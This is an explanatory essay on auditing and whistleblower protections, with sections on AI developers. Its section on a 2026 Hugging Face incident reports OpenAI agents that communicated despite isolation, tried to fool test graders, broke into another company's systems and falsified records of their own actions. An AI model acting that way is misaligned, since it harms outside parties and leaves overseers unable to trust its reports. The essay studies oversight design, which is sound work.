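Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 10 a year from a client she expects to keep for ten years. If reporting a serious problem gives her a 50 per cent chance of losing the client, reporting it costs her 50 on average. If she hides it, she has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and fined 200, so hiding it costs her only 20 on average. A regulator could rerun enough of her tests to raise the chance of catching her to 30 per cent, so that hiding the problem would cost 60. Alternatively, somebody else could choose her clients and pay her the same fee whatever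 she reported. Reporting the problem would then cost her nothing, and even the original penalty would be enough to make hiding it the more expensive choice.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, a few weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997. It had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by using partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts every year.

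Enron chose Andersen as its auditor and paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners met to discuss whether Enron had become too risky to keep as a client. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept Enron. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped one of its accounting experts, Carl Bass, from advising on Enron's accounts. He had objected to several of Enron's transactions.

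Andersen had good access to Enron in most respects. Some of its staff worked permanently in Enron's offices, although Andersen later said Enron had hidden documents about one partnership. Working inside a company lets auditors see more, but it can also make them reluctant to upset people they meet every day.

Some economists expect auditors to stay honest to protect their reputations, since nobody will pay for the approval of a firm known to approve anything. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned less than 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue from Enron, so the firm as a whole had good reason to protect its reputation. But its partners in Houston depended on Enron far more than the firm did. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

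Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and gives the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. It also created a public board to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their own auditors. In 2023, the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors select many audits for their apparent risk, and a deficiency means that the auditors gathered too little evidence, so the accounts may still be accurate. Even so, the figure suggests that auditors need continued inspection.

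### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence about how auditors are selected and paid comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator and 473 factories over two years, and described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

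In a randomized experiment, 240 factories kept the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff later repeated the auditors' measurements at some factories. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the terms of the job seem to have mattered more than the auditors'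 characters.

The factories in the new system also reduced their pollution, with the largest cuts at the worst offenders, because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists reported another experiment in Gujarat, which more than doubled the number of inspections at some factories. Average pollution hardly changed. The regulator mostly penalised extreme violations, and it was already fairly good at finding the factories that committed them.

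The auditing experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements helped most. It also concerned dust levels, which two competent people can measure in the same way. If one team finds 200 milligrams of dust per cubic metre and another finds 140, somebody has probably made a mistake or lied. Two honest teams could disagree much more about whether an AI model would help someone build a weapon.

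### Brazil's audit lottery

Starting in 2003, Brazil's federal government used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit. Federal auditors visited each one, examined how it had spent federal money, published a report and sent it to prosecutors. Mayors could not choose the auditors or withhold their pay.

In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities that the audit lottery had picked before with others that it had picked for the first time. Because the selection was random, the two groups should otherwise have been similar. Those with a past audit had 8 per cent less corruption, and legal action against their officials was 20 per cent more likely.

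An 8 per cent reduction is modest for such a well-designed programme. One explanation is that an audit cannot recover money or remove a mayor by itself. Avis and colleagues modelled politicians' incentives and attributed most of the reduction to fear of legal and other penalties rather than to elections. That division depends on the model's assumptions, but it fits the results from Gujarat, where factories also faced penalties.

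Brazil's auditors were independent of the mayors but not of the president, because their agency belonged to the federal executive. The same is true of many government auditors. A ministry may audit a company or a city well but itself poorly, which is one reason to have private auditors as well.

### A proposal for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of private auditors, some of them nonprofits, for the companies that build the most capable AI. The auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best work elsewhere in the industry.

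Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: misuse of models, unintended model behavior, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. Because a model can do damage inside the company before any customer uses it, they would test more than the finished product. They would also examine how the company uses its own models, protects its computers and makes decisions about safety. They might read training records and meeting minutes, interview staff, and look inside the models.

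Much of this material is secret for good reasons. A full description of a developer's defences would help anyone trying to get past them. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that other industries already use, such as letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Directors, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or an edited version.

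They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly facts about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
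| 3 | Much the same, taking fewer of the company's assurances for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The last row shows the limits of today's AI audits. An auditor at the lower levels can catch an honest company's mistakes, and may well catch a careless lie, but cannot rule out determined deception. The audits now available are therefore better at correcting mistakes than at protecting against a developer that has turned bad. They still help against such a developer, because deceiving a good auditor takes work and usually requires help from staff who might object.

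Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want a waiting period before anyone moves between an audit firm and a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. For example, developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and a lottery could assign the auditors, as in Gujarat. But a lottery works best with many qualified firms. If only three teams in the world can do the work and two of them have advised the developer, only one independent team is left.

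An audit also goes out of date quickly, because a developer may alter a model a week after the auditors leave. Each finding would therefore list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. Automated monitoring would check for changes between full audits. This would help when models are released faster than anyone can review them, although someone would still have to decide which changes mattered.

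The main argument for private auditors is practical. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise, staff or speed. A second argument follows from the case for separate checks. If one ministry did all the auditing, a single bad appointment could corrupt every audit in the country, and a government could use its inspections to punish companies it disliked. One bad appointment would not corrupt several private firms at once, but they could still fail together because they would all be selling to the same few customers.

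The proposal gives government a part in dealing with this. A nonprofit body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to the body's standards. Financial auditors have worked under a similar arrangement since Enron, but someone would still have to check the nonprofit body itself. Several of the proposal's many authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, and those organisations could gain from a larger market for audits.

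### Who controls the tests

An evaluation team can choose its own questions but still need the developer's help to answer them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) separate authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computers, data, money and access to models it needs. They count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

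Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and the roles of ten national institutes in three international exercises that tested AI models. In one exercise, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute designed new tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. The Kenyan researchers received credit as co-authors, but nothing shows that they could have repeated the test if they had doubted the result.

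Across the African projects, teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This result is almost true by definition, because Adan and colleagues define independence partly as being able to carry on without a supplier's approval, and a team that borrows its computers can hardly do that. The sample is also small and drawn from public documents, which may leave out informal arrangements.

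Their distinction is still useful because a rule about fees would not cover researchers who accept no money from a developer but depend on it for access to every model they test. Even without a threat from the developer, these researchers may soften a criticism to keep that access, much as an accountant might to keep a client.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face in July 2026, as part of the incident that its engineers were slow to understand. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their findings in a 91-page report on 26 August.

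Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms of their investigation in unusual detail. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they found gaps in the data. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of one of its models for the analysis, which they estimate would have cost about $400,000.

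The auditors read messages the agents had sent one another and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including the agents' written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data, and often got it, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had received test problems that could not be solved as intended and were looking for a way to fool the program that marked the test. OpenAI at first said that its agents were trying to steal the answers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the marking worked. This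 correction had practical value because training the models only to stop looking for answers would have addressed the wrong motive.

Returning gave the investigators better evidence. On the first two visits, they had about 285 records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would tend to miss agents that had seen the messages and done nothing. For the third visit, OpenAI searched more broadly and supplied nearly 1,200 records. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders. They estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity.

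The investigators also could not run the unreleased model that had done most of the damage, so they could not test how it would behave in slightly different conditions. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not run it either. In at least 7 per cent of the records, agents had falsified some of the entries about their own actions. The falsifications that the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out others that were harder to detect. They therefore had to consider tampering by the software under investigation, as well as the tampering by a client that an accountant may worry about.

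They could not read everything either. Three people would each have had to read about 72 records a day for six days, and a typical record was longer than a shelf of books. So they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say that the model's analysis contained errors and often favoured the agents it was reading about, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. This is an example of correlated failure, since the investigators and the company relied on the same model. Repeating part of the analysis with a rival developer's model would have reduced the problem, if OpenAI had been willing to share the records with that developer.

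OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The agreement excluded the earlier misbehaviour that began in May, the damage that continued after 13 July, how training had produced this behaviour, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and whether its planned repairs would work. Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected to the short visit and the narrow scope.

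METR had called for much more than a six-day visit. According to The Decoder, it wanted outside investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents, and it thought a full investigation might take weeks or months. It also accepted that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The visit was a good first inquiry, but nobody had asked the investigators to check whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, so it isn't evidence of a fix.

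The two sides reached a sensible compromise on publication. OpenAI could remove any confidential information, but the investigators could still describe the terms of their work and say whether the cuts had removed anything important. They reported one important cut, about how the unreleased model was trained and used. OpenAI also commented on the draft's tone and emphasis, and the investigators made some changes in response, but readers cannot tell how much those changes mattered.

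OpenAI published its own report, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. It covers a longer period, and OpenAI says it hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate the main findings. But Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the instructions researchers gave the agents. The outside investigators had asked about those instructions and described them in outline. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was not part of their job.

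Platformer notes that no law required OpenAI to release this much detail. The company deserves credit for doing so, but because the disclosure was voluntary, the investigation was not strictly a check. The next developer with an embarrassing incident can refuse an investigation or invite people who ask easier questions.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should both check that those controls work. A committee of independent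 directors should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The layers are sensible and resemble how large companies already manage financial risk. They also go beyond what most developers had promised in writing. In the December 2025 scores for twelve safety frameworks, seven companies received zero for internal audit.

But the signatories accepted no legal duties. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring also describes the approach as corporate self-policing in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. These meetings could spread good practices quickly, but they also let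 the audited companies decide what the auditors should look for.

| Question | Gujarat experiment | Hugging Face investigation | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | A random draw | OpenAI | Each company |
| Who pays? | A central fund | Nobody, though OpenAI supplied computing | Left open, so probably each company |
| What access? | Measurements at the factory | Records and interviews that OpenAI agreed to provide | Left to each company and its auditor |
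| Who receives the report? | The state regulator | The public, after OpenAI's cuts | A committee of the company's board |
| Who must act? | The regulator, at its discretion | Nobody | The board committee, under a voluntary promise |

The accord's rules for selecting and paying auditors are closer to Gujarat's old system than to the one that worked. Its board committee is better than having nobody to respond, and it could insist on honest audits if it wanted them. But an audit committee does not guarantee honest audits, since Enron had one too.

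Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves a critical gap because it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep their promise, one with a thorough audit and the other with a brief check of a few controls. An auditor might even assess safeguards it had helped design. Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business ties and state plainly what they did not examine. She adds that people who understand AI models may know little about auditing a company's management, and that experienced auditors may know little about AI.

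Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so the rules she proposes would probably bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a similar commentary also by someone in the trade, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both writers have an obvious interest in keeping out cheaper rivals, but they are right about the danger of undercutting. A factory in Gujarat had little reason to pay for a careful audit when a cheaper auditor would report a reading just under the limit. Accreditation alone would not have stopped this, because Gujarat's auditors already needed the regulator's approval, and most still misreported until somebody changed how they got their work and checked their results.

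### Licences, subpoenas and the duty to reply

State law could supply some of what the accord lacks. California's 2025 law on frontier developers requires the largest ones to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reports that the state's legislature passed SB 813, a bill on "independent verification organisations", in 2026. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection against lawsuits.

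A licence shows who is qualified, and legal protection gives developers a reason to seek an audit they might otherwise avoid. But if developers can choose among several licensed bodies, and every certificate brings the same protection, they will be tempted to choose the least demanding one. The state could reduce this risk by assigning each developer a certifier, or by withdrawing the protection from a developer that had misled its certifier. It could also repeat a sample of each body's tests and publish the differences, as the researchers' technical staff did for Gujarat's auditors.

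None of this would get investigators into a company that refused to admit them. Common Dreams quotes two researchers from the Institute for Law & AI, who point out that everyone known to have examined the Hugging Face incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and bring in outside experts such as METR. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and can issue subpoenas.

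Compulsion may make people less open. The OpenAI researchers whom Wijk and colleagues met were helpful and forthcoming, and they might have said less with a company lawyer beside them. American aviation law partly addresses this problem by barring the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue and prove the facts with other evidence, but witnesses have less reason to fear that the board's conclusions will decide the case.

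The board also shows how an investigator can have influence without a veto. It cannot order an airline or a regulator to do anything, but when it sends a safety recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. A similar rule for AI developers would take them little time and create a public record of the warnings they rejected. The rule would suit most audit findings, but it would be too slow if a model were already attacking other companies' computers. In that case, somebody would need the power to stop the model at once.

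An investigator with subpoena power still has to know that something has happened. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had by then disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, no outsider would have had reason to ask for the records. Employees would have known first, and an auditor would have found out only if one of them felt safe enough to tell her.

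## Whistleblower channels

A whistleblower channel is a protected way for people inside an organization to report danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act. Employees may have helped write the records an auditor is shown, so they may know what those records leave out. In the audit-office example, the auditors could check every figure the treasury gave them and never learn of a second set of accounts that several clerks knew about.

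Insiders are a strong check partly because there are many of them. Suppose 20 people know about a serious problem, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 1 per cent, the chance that anyone reports it falls to 18 per cent. A confidentiality agreement that all 20 have signed can have the same effect, because it deters all of them at once. The chance also falls when fewer people know, as may happen once AI agents do the work.

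Employees can also miss problems, as OpenAI's engineers did before the attack on Hugging Face. Few people will risk their careers to send a report if they expect nobody to read it.

### The parts of a channel

A whistleblowing law has to define who counts as a whistleblower. If it covers only current employees, a company can threaten people as they leave and give its most sensitive work to contractors, whom the law doesn't protect.

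The law also has to settle what people may report. Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect only reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking. This limit works badly for a new technology, because some of the worst dangers may not be illegal yet.

Whistleblowers have to trade off speed, power and secrecy when they choose whom to tell. A manager can often fix a problem fastest, but may be responsible for it. A regulator can demand documents if it has the staff and the legal power. A newspaper can embarrass both, but cannot warn the public without informing criminals and rivals too. Most whistleblower laws therefore protect reports to managers and officials more readily than reports to the press.

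Employees rarely see enough to prove that they are right, so laws usually require only a reasonable belief. If the law protected only correct reports, most employees with concerns worth hearing would stay silent. A report can be worth investigating even when it is probably wrong. If an investigation costs $50,000 and would prevent $100 million in harm if the danger were real, it is worth doing even when the chance that the employee is right is only 1 in 1,000, because the expected harm prevented is $100,000.

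Anonymity protects whistleblowers before any retaliation occurs, while remedies help them only afterwards. Investigators still need to ask anonymous whistleblowers questions, so good systems include an encrypted mailbox where the two can exchange messages. In a small team, such as one of four people, the details of a report may still reveal who wrote it.

Remedies usually include getting the job back, lost pay and damages. Suppose an engineer who reports a problem has a 40 per cent chance of losing her job and, with it, $800,000 in pay. Her expected loss is $320,000. An even chance of winning back that pay in court cuts the expected loss to $160,000. Double back pay, which the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers to people who report securities violations, would cut it to zero, leaving aside legal fees and the difficulty of finding another job.

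A whistleblower's protection depends heavily on what she must prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated to the dismissal. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Many federal laws make retaliation easier to prove by requiring the employee to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then show, with strong evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

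Some governments go further and pay people for useful information. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from fraud.

### Who finds corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales identified who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases not revealed by a company's own leadership, employees revealed 17 per cent, industry regulators and the media 13 per cent each, auditors about 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, 7 per cent.

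Employees reported fraud despite strong reasons to keep quiet. In 82 per cent of the cases that named the employee, the person claimed to have lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. The study could include only frauds that were eventually discovered, so it cannot show how many employees knew of a fraud and said nothing.

Dyck and colleagues studied the effect of financial rewards using the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies that cheat the federal government and keep 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. The act matters most in healthcare, because the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The number of healthcare cases was small, and medical fraud may be easier for staff to recognise, but rewards plausibly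 explain much of the gap.

The act also brings in a great deal of money. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025) reports that whistleblowers' tips accounted for about 70 per cent of the civil fraud money the United States recovered from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion. The figure does not show how much of that money the government would have recovered without the tips.

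To separate cause from coincidence more easily than earlier work could, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, used appeals court rulings that changed the incentives to sue under the False Claims Act in some parts of the country but not others. Where incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits, the government spent longer investigating them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. This suggests that rewards did not mainly attract opportunists, whose lawsuits should have lowered that share.

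The Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties in successful cases worth more than $1 million. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies that already faced similar state laws with companies for which the threat was new. They estimated that accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 per cent at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. This estimate is less certain than it looks because researchers can observe only the frauds that come to light.

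In 2014, Britain's financial regulators reviewed the American programmes and found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. The 2021 study of court rulings considerably weakens that conclusion, at least for fraud against the government.

### False reports, leaked secrets and damaged trust

Rewards can bring in more reports than a regulator can investigate. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Suppose a regulator can investigate 100 reports and receives 100, 20 of them sound. It will find 20 real problems. If a reward attracts 200 more reports, 20 of them sound, there are 40 problems to find, but a regulator that still investigates only 100, picked at random, will find about 13. The reward helps only if the regulator hires more investigators or can quickly set the weak reports aside.

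A false report can also ruin the career of someone who did nothing wrong. Protecting people who make honest mistakes means accepting some of this harm, though the law can still punish those who lie. Confidential investigations protect both the accused and the accuser.

An employee who published a model's weights or a developer's security weaknesses to prove her point might cause the harm she feared. But a company can use this danger as an excuse to keep everything secret. A trusted recipient inside government reduces the problem, because the employee can hand over the full evidence without publishing it.

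The effect on trust is harder to measure. Researchers who fear that a colleague will report them may stop writing down their doubts, which would leave auditors with poorer records. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020) is more encouraging. It drew on more than a million reports that employees had made through companies' internal systems, and found that companies whose staff used the systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. This may be only because employees are more willing to speak at better-run companies, but the result does not fit the idea that frequent complaints are a sign of a badly run one.

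Rewards could also tempt people to wait. If a problem would bring a $5 million penalty today and a $50 million penalty next year, an employee entitled to 20 per cent would gain $9 million by waiting. Waiting is especially dangerous when the harm is a disaster rather than a theft. Someone who warns about a lawful model would also receive nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and "A Right to Warn"

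When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He refused, though he risked losing shares he had already earned, which Sayidali and colleagues value at nearly $2 million. The law gave him little protection, but OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms. A company can silence people without dismissing them, and a whistleblower channel open only to current employees would not have covered him.

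In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not illegal.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI developers for four commitments. Developers should not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by taking away employees' shares. They should set up an anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They should let staff discuss risks openly while protecting trade secrets. Until an adequate channel exists, they should not retaliate against employees who publicly disclose confidential information about risks.

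Companies have the most reason to resist the last commitment, because it would let each employee judge for herself whether the official channel was good enough. But the commitment also gives companies a strong motive to build a good channel.

A separate group of whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. According to Luskin, they alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its approval before telling federal authorities anything and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI says it has since corrected its agreements.

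### A dangerous model that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer in a developer's San Francisco office works on products that use a new model, not on the model's safety. She believes that agents running on the model will sometimes break into hospitals' computers while carrying out other tasks, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. She expects each break-in to put two or three patients' lives at risk. The company has followed its published safety framework and, as far as she knows, broken no law. Her manager has heard her concerns and decided to release the model anyway.

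California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier developers, would not protect her if she reported this to the state's attorney general. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed this group and weakened the safeguards. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but it protects reports of lawbreaking, and she has no lawbreaking to report.

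Even if she moved to the safety team, the harm she fears would be too small to qualify for protection. SB 53 protects a warning about a lawful danger only if the danger results from a "catastrophic risk". This means a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A hundred break-ins that killed two or three people each would kill about 250 in total, but none would come near the threshold.

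SB 53 has some good features for the people it does cover. Large developers must let them report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on any investigation. Safety staff may also report any violation of SB 53 itself, such as a developer ignoring its own framework, regardless of how large the danger is.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect the engineer whatever her job. It covers reports of breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Her manager's decision to go ahead would be such a failure. She would only have to reasonably believe that it was, and could report it inside the company, to a federal agency or to Congress.

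Federal courts have long interpreted this phrase because it already applies to civil servants. In 2003, Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told a newspaper that staff shortages were making parks and a busy road less safe, and the government later dismissed her. The courts considered how likely, imminent and serious the potential harm was. They did not require a prediction of 50 deaths, and she won her job back in 2011.

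SB 53's threshold depends on the size of a single disaster, while the federal standard depends more on how concrete and serious the danger is. The federal standard could therefore exclude some fears of much larger disasters. An employee who believes that AI will someday escape human control, but cannot describe how or when, might not have a "specific" danger to report. He would have the same problem under SB 53, which requires a danger to be specific and substantial as well as catastrophic.

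The European Union's AI Act takes a third approach by requiring companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include serious harm to public health and safety. A developer that fails to make its model reasonably safe may therefore be breaking the law even if no rule names the specific danger. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel that accepts anonymous reports of breaches and lets the office reply through a secure mailbox.

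The channel opened before the EU's general whistleblower rules began to cover breaches of the AI Act in August 2026. The rules protect contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and an employer that punishes someone after a report must prove that it had another reason. In some cases, including imminent danger, they also protect people who go public. But if the developer has met all its duties, a report that its model is still dangerous may fall outside the rules. The engineer works in San Francisco, so European employment protections would probably not save her job, though a colleague in Paris would be in a better position.

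| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Staff who handle serious safety risks | Employees, contractors, applicants and others | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Legal breaches, weak security and poor responses to specific dangers |
| Who may receive it | Attorney general, federal authorities, some people in the company | The company, authorities and sometimes the public | The company, federal agencies and Congress |
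| Reward | None | None | None |
| Does it protect the engineer? | No | Doubtful, because she works in California | Yes, if Congress passes it |

A whistleblower in New York might not have to wait for Congress to protect her. Sayidali and colleagues note that most states protect only reports of legal violations, but New York is an exception. Its general whistleblower law also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, in any industry.

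### The federal bill in December 2026

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, and it went to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions. The office of its lead sponsor, Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley, reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

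Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also submitted nearly the same text on 24 June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it as amendment 6115 and notes that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table". That order made the amendment available for senators to take up, but did not mean they had accepted it.

The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The full Senate never voted on its own version. Democrats objected to it over military spending and the conflict with Iran, and it stalled after leaving committee. Staff from both chambers still began negotiating a joint text in September, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

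In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the final package could appear within days and that leaders had approved adding three measures on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. It was still unclear whether the package would include the whistleblower amendment. The negotiators can add it without a separate vote and don't have to explain why if they leave it out.

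If they leave it out and the original bill does not pass by 3 January 2027, both will lapse with the current Congress and the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers. This may not hurt the bill, since it has equal numbers of sponsors from each party. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

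Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the rules that California already has. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones, according to its Democratic co-author's office. Lau and colleagues report that the co-author was later reworking the bill to displace only weaker state laws. If Congress displaces SB 53's whistleblower rules without passing the federal protections, safety staff in California could be worse off than they are now.

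### Officials and contractors who report the state

Suppose a border agency uses an AI system to choose which travellers to search, and someone discovers that an official has adjusted it to pick out journalists who criticised the agency. How safely the whistleblower can report this depends on who employs them and whether the system is classified.

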